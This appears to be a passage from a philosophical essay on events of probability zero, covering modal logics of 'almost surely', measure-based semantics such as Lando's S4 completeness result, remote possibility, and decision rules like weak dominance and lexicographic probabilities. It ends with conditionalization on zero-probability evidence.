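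Kochiras argues that "it's possible that" sometimes expresses what a speaker's beliefs leave open, whatever she knows, and Easwaran also allows a version of regularity based on this kind of possibility. The second bay would then be impossible for the mate, and the mismatch would disappear. But a belief-based W needs a kind of full belief stronger than credence 1. Otherwise, a person throwing a dart would believe of each point on the board that the dart will miss it, and her beliefs together would leave the dart nowhere to land.

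## Can "almost surely" be treated as a kind of necessity?

Although credence 1 is weaker than full belief, "it has probability 1 that" works much like "necessarily". Mathematicians who have proved that something happens almost surely often then reason as though it always happens, and this rarely causes errors.

Halpern (2013), in *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty*, writes Cert(p) for "p has probability 1" and studies Cert as a modal operator. Every kind of necessity has a matching kind of possibility: p is possible if its negation isn't necessary. If Cert is the necessity, p is possible when its negation has probability below 1, which means that p has positive probability. This reading therefore makes "the dart hits the middle line", which has probability zero, impossible. The reading could still be useful if Cert otherwise followed the laws of necessity.

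### Which laws hold?

Suppose p has probability 1, and so does "if p, then q". Whenever q is false, either p is false or the conditional is. Each of those has probability 0, so the probability that q is false is at most 0 + 0, and Cert(q) holds. Cert therefore satisfies the law logicians call K. It also satisfies law D, consistency, because a contradiction has probability 0.

A threshold below 1 would not work as well. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has probability 0.99 of losing. If 0.99 were enough for "necessarily", each ticket would necessarily lose, but "tickets 1 and 2 both lose" would not be necessary, because its probability is only 0.98. With a threshold of 1, any finite conjunction of necessary propositions is also necessary, and with countable additivity so is any countable conjunction. This does not extend to uncountable conjunctions. The dart board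 is like a lottery with uncountably many tickets, where "the dart misses x" has probability 1 for each point x, but "the dart misses every point" has probability 0.

Cert fails law T, which says that whatever is necessary is true. If the dart lands at x, then "the dart misses x" is false, even though it had probability 1.

Halpern proves that, in models with countably many worlds, the worlds where a person is certain of something false have a total probability of 0. Each such world lies outside some event of probability 1, so it has probability 0, and countably many zeros add up to 0.

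When a dart is thrown at a board, whether a person is almost surely right about everything she is certain of depends on how many sentences there are. For any one sentence, the outcomes where it is both certain and false form a set of probability 0. If there are only countably many sentences, the union of these sets also has probability 0, so she is almost surely right about every sentence she is certain of. But if there is a sentence "the dart misses x" for every point x, then wherever the dart lands, one of these sentences is false even though she was certain of it.

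### Being sure of one's own probabilities

We can also apply Cert to itself, as in "she is certain that she is certain that p". Whether such statements are true depends on what she thinks about her own probabilities. In *On the Triviality of High-Order Probabilistic Beliefs*, Samet (1997) uses "triviality" for the axiom that a person is certain of her own degrees of belief. The simplest way to satisfy it is to use the same probability measure at every world, as Halpern does at first. Cert(p) is then true at every world or at none.

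This adds two laws. If Cert(p) is true, it is true at every world, so Cert(Cert(p)) is also true (law 4). If Cert(p) is false, it is false at every world, so she is certain that she isn't certain of p (law 5). Together with K and D, these laws make up the logic KD45. Halpern proves that KD45 is complete for models with one fixed measure, meaning that every formula true at all worlds of all such models follows from its axioms.

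KD45 was already a standard logic of belief. People can believe things that are false, even if their beliefs are consistent and they always know what they believe. "Almost surely" is therefore logically closer to belief than to necessity. If every world has positive probability, law T also holds, and the logic becomes S5, a standard logic of knowledge and necessity. On countable models, the two logics differ only because of worlds with probability 0.

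Laws 4 and 5 can fail if she isn't sure of her own probabilities. Suppose she is certain of p, but thinks there is an even chance that her credence in p is only 0.9. Then Cert(p) is true and Cert(Cert(p)) is false.

Even in KD45, one can prove that the implication from Cert(p) to p has probability 1. If p has probability 1, the implication can be false only where p is false. If p has a lower probability, Cert(p) is false everywhere, so the implication is true everywhere. The person with the dart is therefore certain, for each point x, that she isn't mistaken in ruling x out. She is right to be certain, on the usual way of assigning probabilities, although one of those certainties is bound to be false.

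### No set of accessible worlds gives this operator

Could we choose the accessible worlds in Kripke's semantics so that "true at every accessible world" means "true with probability 1"?

Suppose R is a set of points on the board such that an event has probability 1 if and only if it contains all of R. For any point x, the event "every point except x" has probability 1, so it contains R, and therefore x is not in R. R is therefore empty. The impossible event contains every member of an empty set, so it would have probability 1. But its probability is 0, so there is no such set R.

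The argument works the same way whichever world's accessible set we look for. It requires every point to have probability 0, but the distribution doesn't have to be uniform. For each point x, the event "every point except x" has probability 1, but no point belongs to all of these events.

When there are countably many outcomes, the set of outcomes with positive probability is a suitable R. Those outcomes have total probability 1, so any event that contains them all has probability 1, while any event that omits one of them has probability less than 1. Halpern calls this set the support and shows that different conditions on it yield different modal logics when the measure varies from world to world.

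No suitable R exists even for a mixed distribution, like that of the machine that prints 0 half the time. R would have to exclude every number except 0, because each of the others has probability 0. But if R contained only 0, the event "the machine prints 0" would have probability 1 instead of 1/2.

Mathematicians also use "support" for the smallest closed set of probability 1. The dart has a support in this sense, and if its distribution is uniform, the support is the whole board. But the board with one point removed also has probability 1 and doesn't contain the whole board, so "almost surely" isn't equivalent to "at every point of the support" in this sense either.

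### Listing the events instead

We can define necessity without accessible worlds by listing the events that count as necessary. Dana Scott and Richard Montague independently proposed semantics of this type, now called neighbourhood semantics, around 1970. Each world has a family of events, and "necessarily p" is true at a world if the event that p belongs to that world's family. For Cert, the family consists of all events of probability 1.

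The events of probability 1 form a filter. This means that the family contains the overlap of any two of its members and every event larger than a member, but not the impossible event. The events that contain a fixed non-empty set R also form a filter, so Kripke's semantics is a special case. The overlap of any collection of events that contain R, even an uncountable one, still contains R. On a dart board, the overlap of countably many events of probability 1 also has probability 1, but the overlap of uncountably many may not.

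We can't detect this difference with a finite formula. For example, the sentences "the dart lands to the left of the middle line" and "the dart misses the middle line" divide the points of the board into three groups. The points to the left of the line have probability 1/2, those to the right have 1/2, and those on the line have 0. We can replace each group with a single world, and make the left and right worlds accessible from all three worlds and the line world accessible from none. "The dart misses the middle line" is then true at every accessible world but false at the line world, so law T fails in the same way as on the board. Every formula built from these two sentences with "not", "and" and Cert has the same truth value at each world as at the points that world replaces. The same method works for any finite number of sentences, because k sentences divide the board into at most 2ᵏ groups.

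It even works for a countable list of sentences, if the list includes every sentence we can build from its members in this way. Let R contain the outcomes at which every sentence on the list with probability 1 is true. R leaves out only countably many events of probability 0, so it has probability 1. A sentence on the list therefore has probability 1 if and only if it is true throughout R.

This doesn't contradict the proof about the dart board, because no sentence on the list singles out a point of R. If a sentence on the list were true only at x, its negation would have probability 1, and x would not be in R. R still contains uncountably many points, each with probability 0, and they are accessible only for that reason. If we add the sentence "the dart misses x" to the list for some x in R, we have to remove x from R.

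This changes if we allow countably infinite conjunctions. Any endless sequence of coin tosses then has a sentence that describes it exactly, such as "the first toss lands heads, and the second lands tails, and the third lands tails, and …". There are uncountably many of these sentences. Each has probability 0, so its negation has probability 1, and the argument that R is empty for the dart also applies to the coin.

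Bezhanishvili, de Groot and Moss (2026), in *Modal Measurable Logics via a Modal Loomis-Sikorski Representation Theorem*, study modal logics with countable conjunctions and disjunctions. They keep an accessibility relation but interpret formulas only up to differences in a designated family of sets, typically those of probability 0. They write that this step "seems unavoidable" for both technical and conceptual reasons.

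### Merging events that differ by probability 0

If exceptions of probability 0 are the problem, we can try to remove them before introducing necessity. Scott (2012) did this with the measurable subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, treating two of them as the same if they differ by a set of probability 0. Merging doesn't always identify open sets with closed ones, so the merged events keep a topological structure, which made the approach interesting for modal logic. Lando's *Probabilistic Semantics for Modal Logic* (2012) worked out much of the theory.

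The idea goes back to Alfred Tarski and J. C. C. McKinsey in the 1930s and 1940s, long before Kripke. A set of points on a line is open if each of its points has an interval around it that lies wholly inside the set. The interior of a set is its largest open subset. Tarski and McKinsey read "necessarily p" as the interior of the set of points where p is true. This let them derive the axioms of the modal logic S4 from the usual axioms for interiors. S4 contains laws K, T and 4 but not law 5.

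Scott's version applies the same idea to merged events. Suppose a number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the probability of an interval is its length. For an event A, let □A, the necessity of A, be the union of all open sets that each lie inside A except for a set of probability 0.

The union of all these open sets also lies inside A up to probability 0, even though there can be uncountably many of them, each with its own exceptions. This is because every open set is a union of intervals with rational endpoints, and there are only countably many such intervals. The exceptions in each interval used have total probability 0, so the exceptions in all of them together do too. □A is therefore the largest open event that lies inside A up to probability 0.

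Unlike Cert(A), □A can be true at some points and false at others. It holds at a point if A is true throughout some small interval around that point, except possibly on a set of probability 0, so it is closer to "robustly true" than to "certain". For example, if A is the event that X is at most 1/2, Cert(A) is false. But □A is the open interval from 0 to 1/2, because A holds without exception near every number in it. □A therefore has probability 1/2, the same as A.

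The two operators do agree about what is almost sure. If A has probability 1, it contains the whole interval from 0 to 1 except for a set of probability 0, so □A also has probability 1. Conversely, □A lies inside A except for a set of probability 0, so it cannot have a higher probability than A. The same fact restores law T in a weakened form. A point in □A may lie outside A, but the set of such points has probability 0, so it no longer counts once sets that differ by probability 0 are merged.

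### The irrationals and a set full of gaps

The irrational numbers between 0 and 1 show why we have to merge events first. Every interval contains fractions, so the set of irrationals has an empty interior, and in Tarski's semantics "X is irrational" is necessary nowhere. But the fractions are countable, so their total length is 0. Once we merge events, the set of irrationals is the same event as the whole interval. The whole interval is open, so "X is irrational" is necessary.

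Lando uses this example to explain why we can't just take the interior of any set that represents a merged event. The interior of the whole interval is the whole interval, but the interior of the irrationals is empty, so the same event would have two different necessities. The definition of □A avoids this by considering every open set that lies inside A up to probability 0.

But an event can have a high probability and still have an empty necessity. Start with the interval from 0 to 1 and remove an open interval of length 1/4 from its middle. This leaves two pieces, from 0 to 3/8 and from 5/8 to 1. Remove an open interval of length 1/16 from the middle of each, then one of length 1/64 from the middle of each of the four remaining pieces, and so on. The total length removed is

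1/4 + 2/16 + 4/64 + … = 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2.

The remaining set K is closed and has probability 1/2. It contains no interval, because each step leaves pieces at most half as long as before.

Every open interval I, however short, contains a point outside K. Because K is closed, I also contains a small interval around that point that misses K, and this interval has positive length. So no open interval lies inside K, even if we ignore sets of probability 0, and □K is therefore empty. Although X has an even chance of being in K, the probability that "X is in K" is necessary is 0.

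K also shows that law 5 fails here. The complement of K is open, so if X is outside K, it is necessarily outside K. If X is inside K, which has probability 1/2, it is not necessarily outside K. Law 5 would make this lack of necessity itself necessary, which would require X to be in □K, but □K is empty.

### Lando's completeness theorem

Lando proves that S4 is exactly the logic of this semantics. A formula is provable in S4 if and only if it has probability 1 whatever events we assign to its letters.

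For the harder half, suppose S4 doesn't prove some formula. By a classic theorem, the formula is then false at some world in a finite Kripke model, and we can choose the model so that every world is accessible from that world, called the root. Lando copies this model onto the interval from 0 to 1 by labelling points with worlds. The points of K get the root as their label, and the intervals removed while building K get labels from all the worlds in rotation.

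Inside a removed interval with label w, Lando builds a smaller copy of K. The points of this copy keep the label w, and the intervals removed while building it get labels from the worlds accessible from w. The construction then repeats inside those intervals. Each round permanently labels half of the remaining length, so the points that never get a permanent label have total length 0.

If a point has w as its permanent label, then for each world accessible from w, every interval around the point contains a set of positive length whose points have that world as their permanent label. If the interval is short enough, every point in it either has one of these worlds as its permanent label or never gets a permanent label. "At every accessible world" in the finite model therefore corresponds to "almost everywhere nearby" on the line, and the formula fails on a set of positive length.

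Lando can make the formula fail on a set of probability as close to 1 as we like by using copies of K that fill almost all of each interval. Fernández-Duque extends completeness to any subset of Euclidean space with positive measure, such as a dart board, and adds a second operator meaning "everywhere". After merging, "everywhere" can only mean "with probability 1", so the second operator serves the same purpose as Cert, with no exceptions to law T.

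### What merging loses

The drawback is that "the dart hits the middle line" becomes the same event as "the dart both hits and misses the middle line", because both have probability 0 and so merge with the impossible event. Any operator that we define on merged events therefore gives the same result for both.

In particular, we can't bring back ordinary possibility as an extra operator. Bezhanishvili and colleagues require that if an event is in the designated family, the event that it is possible must be in the family too. Without this condition, applying "possibly" to two descriptions of the same merged event could give different results. But if the dart could land anywhere, every point is accessible from every other. "Possibly the dart hits x" is then true everywhere, although "the dart hits x" has probability 0, so this accessibility relation violates the condition. Other relations satisfy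 it, such as one that gives each state of a probability-preserving process access only to the next state.

Lando agrees that events of probability 0 are possible, and proposes to ignore them and see what follows. This may also suit philosophers who think that space has no points, only regions, each with a smaller region inside it, because on their view removing the points loses no event. But this defence doesn't help with the coin. "Heads on every toss" isn't about points of space, and we can understand it, yet ignoring events of probability 0 would make it a contradiction.

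Cosyns's specially built spaces have a similar drawback. In them, a statement is necessary exactly when it has probability 1, but only because the spaces leave out every statement that is possible but has probability 0, such as "heads on every toss".

### Remote and appreciable possibility

To keep such statements, we need to distinguish events that are impossible, possible with probability 0, and possible with positive probability. Wenmackers (2024) does this with two new operators in *Remote Possibilities in Branching Time Structures*.

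In branching time, a moment can have several possible futures but only one past, so the moments form a tree. A history is a complete course of events, a path through the tree that never stops. For an endless series of coin tosses, the tree splits in two at every toss. There are 2ⁿ possible moments just after the nth toss, and each history is an endless sequence of heads and tails. A statement is possible at a moment if it is true in at least one history that passes through that moment, and settled if it is true in all of them.

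Wenmackers adds a theory of probability that allows infinitesimal values and assigns probability 0 only to the empty set. For a fair coin, every history has the same infinitesimal probability. A statement is appreciably possible at a moment if its probability there, rounded to the nearest real number, is positive. It is remotely possible if its probability there is infinitesimal but not 0. Everything possible is therefore either appreciably or remotely possible, but not both.

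Before the first toss, "the coin lands heads on every toss" is true in exactly one history, so it has infinitesimal probability ε and is only remotely possible. After twenty heads in a row, the probability of that history has risen by a factor of 1,048,576, but it is still infinitesimal, so the possibility is still remote. Once the coin lands tails, no history through the present moment has heads on every toss, so the statement has probability 0 and is impossible.

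The opposite statement, "the coin lands tails at least once", has probability 1 − ε at the start. It becomes settled only when the first tail appears, because until then one possible history makes it false. Its ordinary probability is 1 both before and after that toss, so Cert can't be used to distinguish the two stages.

The operators also apply to what might have happened. Suppose the first four tosses landed heads, heads, tails, heads. Wenmackers considers the claim that if the third toss had landed heads instead, every toss could have landed heads. On a first proposal, we go back to the last moment that the actual history shares with one in which the third toss lands heads, which is just after the second toss, and suppose that the third toss lands heads. Three heads in a row have probability 1/8, so the probability of heads on every toss, given those three, is ε divided by 1/8, or 8ε.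 The claim is true, but the possibility is remote.

Going back to the last possible moment doesn't always give a sensible answer. The philosopher Storrs McCall, whose account of such conditionals Wenmackers adapts, gives the example "If I had turned left, I would not be in this traffic jam". Turning left might have been dangerous at the last moment it was possible, and nobody who says this has a dangerous turn in mind.

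An alternative is to hold fixed any later events that didn't depend on the change. The fourth toss was independent of the third and in fact landed heads. If we keep it, we condition on four heads instead of three and get 16ε, so the verdict is the same. But if the fourth toss had landed tails, keeping it fixed would rule out heads on every toss, and the counterfactual would be false, while the first proposal would still make it remotely possible.

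Counting the histories in which a statement is true does not reliably show whether it is appreciably or only remotely possible. Wenmackers suggests that, for a fair coin, a statement is appreciably possible if it is true in uncountably many histories, and remotely possible if it is true in at least one but only countably many. The second claim is right, but the first is not. "Every odd-numbered toss lands heads" is true in uncountably many histories, because the even-numbered tosses can land either way. But the probability that the first n odd-numbered tosses all land heads is 1/2ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows, so the statement has ordinary probability 0 and is only remotely possible.

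For any event with an ordinary probability, the verdicts don't depend on infinitesimals. Wenmackers points out that we can use the ordinary probability and check whether the set of histories is empty. If the probability is positive, the event is appreciably possible. If it is 0 and the set isn't empty, the event is remotely possible, which corresponds to what the philosopher Isaac Levi calls a serious possibility with probability 0. If the set is empty, the event is impossible.

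O'Neill's possibility function performs the check for emptiness, with the histories through the present moment as the possibility space W. After twenty heads, the ordinary probability of heads on every toss is still 0, but every toss lands heads in one history in W, so that outcome remains possible.

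## Can events of probability zero be ignored in decisions?

Heads on every toss is a remote possibility, but O'Neill argues that treating it as impossible makes no difference to rational decisions. O'Neill first considers what happens when we delete an event of probability 0 from the sample space.

Deleting an event of probability 0 leaves every other probability unchanged, as with the coin's edge, and only events of probability 0 have this property. O'Neill's Theorem 1, as worded, states only the second point, but both are true and the argument depends on both.

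Ignoring an event of probability 0 doesn't change expected values either. The expected value of an option is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, and an event of probability 0 adds nothing to that average, however large its payoff. This supports O'Neill's claim that a person can ignore such events in her decisions, though at most countably many at once, because deleting every point of a dart board would leave nowhere for the dart to land.

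The claim also assumes that only expected value matters, which isn't part of the theorem. Under this assumption, two options with the same expected value are equally good.

### A free bet that can only lose

Suppose someone offers you a bet in which you lose $1 if the dart lands exactly on the middle line, and otherwise nothing happens. The expected value of accepting is (−$1 × 0) + ($0 × 1) = $0, the same as the expected value of refusing. If expected value is all that counts, you have no reason to refuse. But accepting could cost you a dollar and can't gain you anything.

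If we delete the middle line, accepting and refusing have the same result at every remaining outcome, so there is no longer a reason to refuse. The deletion affects the decision even though it changes no probabilities. Deleting an impossible event has no such effect. If you lose only when the dart both hits and misses the line, you have no reason to refuse even before the deletion.

Vallentyne, in *Standard decision theory corrected*, describes a gamble that pays a million dollars if any of a thousand states occurs, out of infinitely many equally probable ones. Each state has probability 0, so the gamble has an expected value of zero. Yet it is never worse than winning nothing, and in a thousand states it is a million dollars better.

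### Strict coherence

In 1955 Abner Shimony and John Kemeny used bets like these to argue for regularity. They built on the "Dutch book" argument, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. If a person's credences violate the probability axioms, some Dutch book consists of bets that each look fair to her.

Shimony's stricter standard also rules out betting rates that commit a person to bets that can't bring a gain and on which "in at least one possible eventuality he will suffer a positive loss", in the wording of *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968). Kemeny's *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955) proves that the probability axioms are exactly what a person needs to avoid a sure loss. Meeting Shimony's standard requires one more axiom, regularity, which Kemeny calls "highly controversial".

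Brian Skyrms revived the argument in 1980, and Easwaran sets it out roughly as follows:

1. A rational person regards a bet on A as fair, to buy or to sell, if its price is her credence in A times the stake.
2. No rational person regards a bet as fair or favourable if she might lose and can't gain.
3. Someone who sells a $1 bet on A for $0 loses $1 if A is true, and can't gain.
4. Therefore, no rational person has credence 0 in a possible event A.

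If her credence in A were 0, the first premise would make $0 a fair price, but the other two would make it unfair.

A person can accept bets that might lose her money and can't gain her any, even if she gives no event an explicit credence of 0. In an example from *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018), she has the same credence in "it will rain tomorrow" as in "it will rain and be hot tomorrow". Suppose both are 0.5. For £5, she sells a bet that pays £10 if it rains, and for another £5 she buys one that pays £10 if it rains and is hot. If it rains but is not hot, she loses £10, and otherwise she breaks even. She has no credence in "rainy but not hot", but any probability measure that agrees with her two credences gives it 0.

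The second premise depends on what "might" means. According to Tang's *Regularity Reformulated*, Shimony and Kemeny meant logical possibility, while Robert Stalnaker's version used epistemic possibility. Logical possibility is too broad for this argument. It is logically possible that you never existed, but that is no reason to refuse a bet that is free to enter and loses you a dollar if you don't exist.

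A standard of possibility based on what a person knows may be too narrow. Tang gives the example of someone who knows that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE. An impact then lies outside her possibility space W, so she may give it credence 0 and accept a free bet that loses if one occurred. Tang expects most defenders of regularity to object, since the person's evidence isn't beyond question. The dart is an easier case for them, because few people would claim to know that it will miss the middle line.

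### Does a price of zero have to be fair?

One could reject the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* considers someone who must offer odds on a statement she knows is either logically true or logically false. Any betting rate strictly between 0 and 1 exposes her to a sure loss, so she may do better to offer 0 or 1, even if her confidence is in between. But without any link between credences and bets, the Dutch book argument for the ordinary axioms fails too.

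Easwaran keeps the link but weakens the first premise. On his version, a person regards buying a bet as favourable below the price set by her credence, and selling it as favourable above it. The premise no longer covers a bet at exactly that price. If her credence in A is 0, she should sell a $1 bet on A for any positive price, but the premise doesn't settle whether she should sell it for $0.

The ordinary Dutch book argument still works. Suppose someone has credence 0.4 in heads and 0.4 in tails, and is sure that one of them will happen. She will see selling a $1 bet on each outcome for $0.45 as favourable. If she sells both, she collects $0.90 and pays out $1, so she is certain to lose $0.10. The price of the free bet can't be adjusted in this way, since any positive price would give her a chance of a gain.

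Easwaran also has a more general reason to prefer the weaker premise. Suppose a person gives every point on the board credence 0 and sells a $1 bet on each point for $0. She loses $1 wherever the dart lands. If each sale is fair, and any collection of fair bets is also fair, nobody could rationally treat equal areas of the board as equally likely. On the weaker premise, each sale is favourable only at a positive price. Uncountably many positive prices add up to an infinite amount, so she can't be certain to lose.

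The weaker premise still counts against violations of countable additivity, such as the measure Vovk built to make sense of Kolmogorov's remark. On that measure, A is sure to happen eventually but has probability 0 of first happening on any given trial. Someone with these credences finds it favourable to pay 75 cents for a bet that returns $1 if A ever happens. She also finds it favourable to sell a $1 bet on "A first happens on trial 1" for 12.5 cents, on trial 2 for 6.25 cents, and so on, for a total of 25 cents. She wins $1 and pays out $1 if A happens, and does neither if it never happens, so she loses 50 cents either way.

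A defender of regularity might answer that every bet must have an exactly fair price. But if she gives the middle line an infinitesimal credence, as some defenders do, this principle fails for bets priced in ordinary money. Any positive price for a bet on the line favours the seller, and a price of $0 favours the buyer, so no price is exactly fair.

### Breaking ties by weak dominance

Easwaran proposes breaking ties in expected value by using the set of possibilities, which is already part of the standard account of credence. One option weakly dominates another if it does at least as well at every outcome in W and better at one or more of them. A person can compare expected values first and, when they are equal, reject any option that another one weakly dominates. Refusing the free bet weakly dominates accepting it, so she refuses it while keeping her credence in the middle line at exactly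 0.

The tie-breaker never outweighs a difference in expected value. If someone pays you a cent to accept the bet, accepting has an expected value of one cent, and the rule recommends it however large the loss would be. The philosopher Timothy Williamson gives an example in which the loss is torture. Easwaran replies that most people would also refuse a cent in return for a positive probability of torture, however small, so their reluctance doesn't show that probability 0 is special.

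A bigger limitation is that many ties remain. Suppose one bet pays $1 if the dart hits the middle line, and another pays $1 if it hits a particular point away from the line. Both have an expected value of 0, and neither weakly dominates the other, because each wins at an outcome where the other doesn't. Most people would surely choose the line, but the rule doesn't rank the bets, even if the prize for the point is raised to a million dollars.

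We also can't treat unranked options as equally good. Suppose we add another $1 prize to the bet on the line, for a second point that is not on the line and is different from the first point. The improved bet weakly dominates the original, but it is still unranked against the bet on the first point. If the original two bets had been equally good, the improved one would have been better than both.

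### A ranked list of probabilities

To rank more of these bets, we can give a person several probability measures in a fixed order. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) develops such a theory for finitely many outcomes. The person compares options by their expected values on the first measure, and uses each later measure only to break ties left by the earlier ones. Dictionaries order words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

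Their example is a die that might come to rest on an edge. The first measure gives each of the six faces probability 1/6 and each edge 0. The second gives each of the twelve edges 1/12 and each face 0. The table shows how someone who cares only about the expected amount of money would evaluate five bets.

| Bet | Expected value, first measure | Expected value, second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Win $1 if the die shows 1 | 1/6 | 0 |
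| Win $1 if the die shows 2 or rests on any edge | 1/6 | 1 |
| Lose $1 if it rests on any edge | 0 | −1 |
| Win $3 if it rests on one particular edge | 0 | 1/4 |
| Win $1 if it rests on any of the four edges around the 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

She refuses the bet that can only lose, because refusing has a value of 0 on both measures. She also prefers the bet on four edges to the bet on one edge, although neither weakly dominates the other. Between the first two bets, she prefers the one that includes the edges. But if the prize for showing 1 rises above $1 by any amount, the other bet has the higher value on the first measure and she switches to it, so no prize makes her indifferent between the two.

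The die could also balance on a corner, which has probability zero on both measures. Blume and colleagues therefore add a third measure that gives each of the eight corners a probability of 1/8. Every outcome now has a positive probability on some measure, and they prove that a person with such a list never prefers a weakly dominated option. Suppose X weakly dominates Y. Then X's expected value is at least as high as Y's on every measure, and it is higher on any measure that gives positive probability to an outcome where X does better. So X has the higher expected value on the first measure where the two differ.

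The idea is as old as the betting argument. Easwaran reports that Kemeny's 1955 paper also considers what happens without strict coherence, and uses a sequence of assignments in which each basic possibility gets a positive value exactly once. Whether such a sequence satisfies regularity is partly a matter of terminology. The first assignment violates regularity, but the sequence as a whole still distinguishes every possible event from the impossible one.

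The list does require giving up a standard axiom of decision theory. Under this axiom, someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should still prefer X to Y after we mix a small enough chance of Z into X. Let X be winning $1 if the die rests on an edge, Y be winning nothing, and Z be losing $1 if the die shows 1. Any mixture with a positive chance of Z, even one in a billion, has a negative expected value on the first measure, so she prefers Y to the mixture, however large the prize for an edge.

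The method also works less well for a dart. Each measure can give positive probability to only countably many points, so the list would have to be uncountably long to cover the whole board. Some points would then get a positive probability earlier in the list than others. A person would prefer $1 if the dart hits one of the earlier points to a million dollars if it hits a later one, although nothing about the board favours either point.

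### An entry that never happens

Events of probability zero can matter to real decisions, since they are common even in games with only a few possible moves. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm already controls. If the entrant stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters and the incumbent accommodates it, the entrant gets 2 and the incumbent gets 1. If it enters and the incumbent fights, both get 0.

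Suppose the incumbent plans to fight any entry, and the entrant expects this. The entrant would get 0 by entering and 1 by staying out, so it stays out. The incumbent is sure that the entrant will stay out, so it assigns entry a probability of 0. Its plan to fight then has an expected value of 2, the same as a plan to accommodate. Neither firm can raise its expected value by changing its plan alone, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium.

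Whether the entrant should stay out depends on what the incumbent would do after an entry. If the entrant thinks the incumbent would fight with probability q, entering has an expected value of 2(1 − q), and staying out is best only if q is at least 1/2. So we can't delete entry from the game just because it has probability 0. If we did, the incumbent's two plans would become indistinguishable, and the entrant would have nothing to compare with staying out.

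There are only three possible results here, so the counting argument for the dart board doesn't apply. Entry has probability 0 because the entrant chooses to stay out, and that choice depends on what would follow an entry. The probability that the dart hits the line, by contrast, is the same whichever bet you accept.

Weak dominance breaks the incumbent's tie in favor of accommodating. If the entrant stays out, the two plans do equally well, and if it enters, accommodating gets 1 instead of 0. A ranked list of probability measures gives the same answer. The first measure gives staying out probability 1, so both plans have a value of 2. The second gives entry probability 1, so accommodating does better. An entrant that understands this should enter despite the threat to fight.

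We can reach the same result by giving entry a small positive probability ε. Accommodating is then worth 2(1 − ε) + ε = 2 − ε, while fighting is worth 2(1 − ε) = 2 − 2ε, so accommodating is better however small ε is. Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium uses small probabilities of mistakes in this way. In a companion paper, *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (1991), Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel show that ranked lists can replace the mistakes. In two-player games, an equilibrium is perfect exactly when each player's choice is best on a list that gives every move of the other player a positive probability at some level.

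Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, bans probabilities of 0 in finite decision trees. If a choice between a good and a bad consequence comes up only after a chance event of probability 0, both plans have the same expected value at the start, so there is nothing to regret in choosing the bad consequence. Hammond applies the same standard to a choice within a larger tree as to the same choice on its own, so if trees could contain zeros, no consequence would ever be regrettable. His theory also has a continuity condition that excludes lexicographic preferences, so it can't deal with zeros by using lower-ranked criteria to break ties.

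Blume and colleagues think a ban is too restrictive. When the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates, each firm is certain of what the other will do, so it assigns probability 0 to the alternative. Under a ban, the firms could only be nearly certain. That may be a minor drawback in a game this small, but a ban is impossible for a dart board.

The point at which players use the lower measures on their lists also matters. In a sequential equilibrium, as defined by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, players turn to their secondary beliefs only after something contradicts their primary ones. With a ranked list, they use them whenever their primary beliefs leave options tied. Suppose the incumbent must choose its response in secret, before it learns whether the entrant has entered. Nothing has yet contradicted its belief that the entrant will stay out, so a sequential equilibrium allows it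 to choose to fight. With a ranked list it still accommodates, because it uses the unlikely possibility of entry to break the tie between its responses, without waiting for its belief to be contradicted.

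## How can anyone learn something that had probability zero?

If a firm enters a market after its rival gave entry a probability of 0, the rival has to work out what to believe about the newcomer, and the usual rule for learning doesn't help. Under that rule, which philosophers call conditionalization, a person who learns B should adopt as her new credence in any event A her old conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B). Textbooks define this with the ratio formula:

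P(A | B) = P(A ∩ B) / P(B)

Here A ∩ B is the event that A and B both happen. If P(B) is 0, P(A ∩ B) is also 0, because it can't be larger than P(B). The formula then gives 0/0, which is undefined.

Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, argue that the problem of learning from evidence that had probability 0 should worry us even if such evidence is rare, because a theory of rationality should cover every possibility. Such evidence is common in statistics, where every exact reading of a continuous quantity has probability 0.

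### An exact reading

Suppose someone's credences about an unknown quantity θ follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. She measures θ with an instrument whose error is independent of θ and also normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The instrument shows exactly 2.

The ratio formula gives 0/0, but statisticians have a standard answer. They replace probabilities with densities, the heights of the curves whose areas are probabilities. The new density of θ is proportional to its old density multiplied by the density of a reading of 2 given θ:

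e^(−θ²/2) × e^(−(2 − θ)²/2) = e^(−1) × e^(−(θ − 1)²)

The right-hand side has the shape of a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/2, so her new credences follow that distribution. The mean is halfway between 0 and 2 because her prior and the instrument are equally precise.

We can check this with the ratio formula by rounding the reading. A reading between 1.95 and 2.05 has positive probability, and conditioning on it gives θ a mean of about 0.9996 and a variance of about 0.5002. As the interval shrinks towards 2, the mean approaches 1 and the variance approaches 1/2. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (Yan, Mills and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two methods agree in the limit if the relevant densities vary continuously with the reading. The interval needn't be centred on 2, and could extend twice as far above it as below.

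Even if all real readings are rounded, and so give only an interval, the answers for exact readings are still useful, because the answer for the interval is an average of the answers for the exact readings inside it. Richard Jeffrey's alternative to conditionalization lets a person become more confident of some propositions without becoming certain of any. But as Easwaran points out, Jeffrey's rule also uses P(A | B), so it is undefined whenever P(A | B) is.

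Possibility is easier to update than probability. In O'Neill's framework, after a person learns C, an event E is still possible if some outcome in her possibility space W belongs to both E and C. This rule involves no division, so it works for every C. After the reading of 2, it is still possible that θ is 7, because the error might have been −5, but it is no longer possible that θ is 7 and the error was 0.

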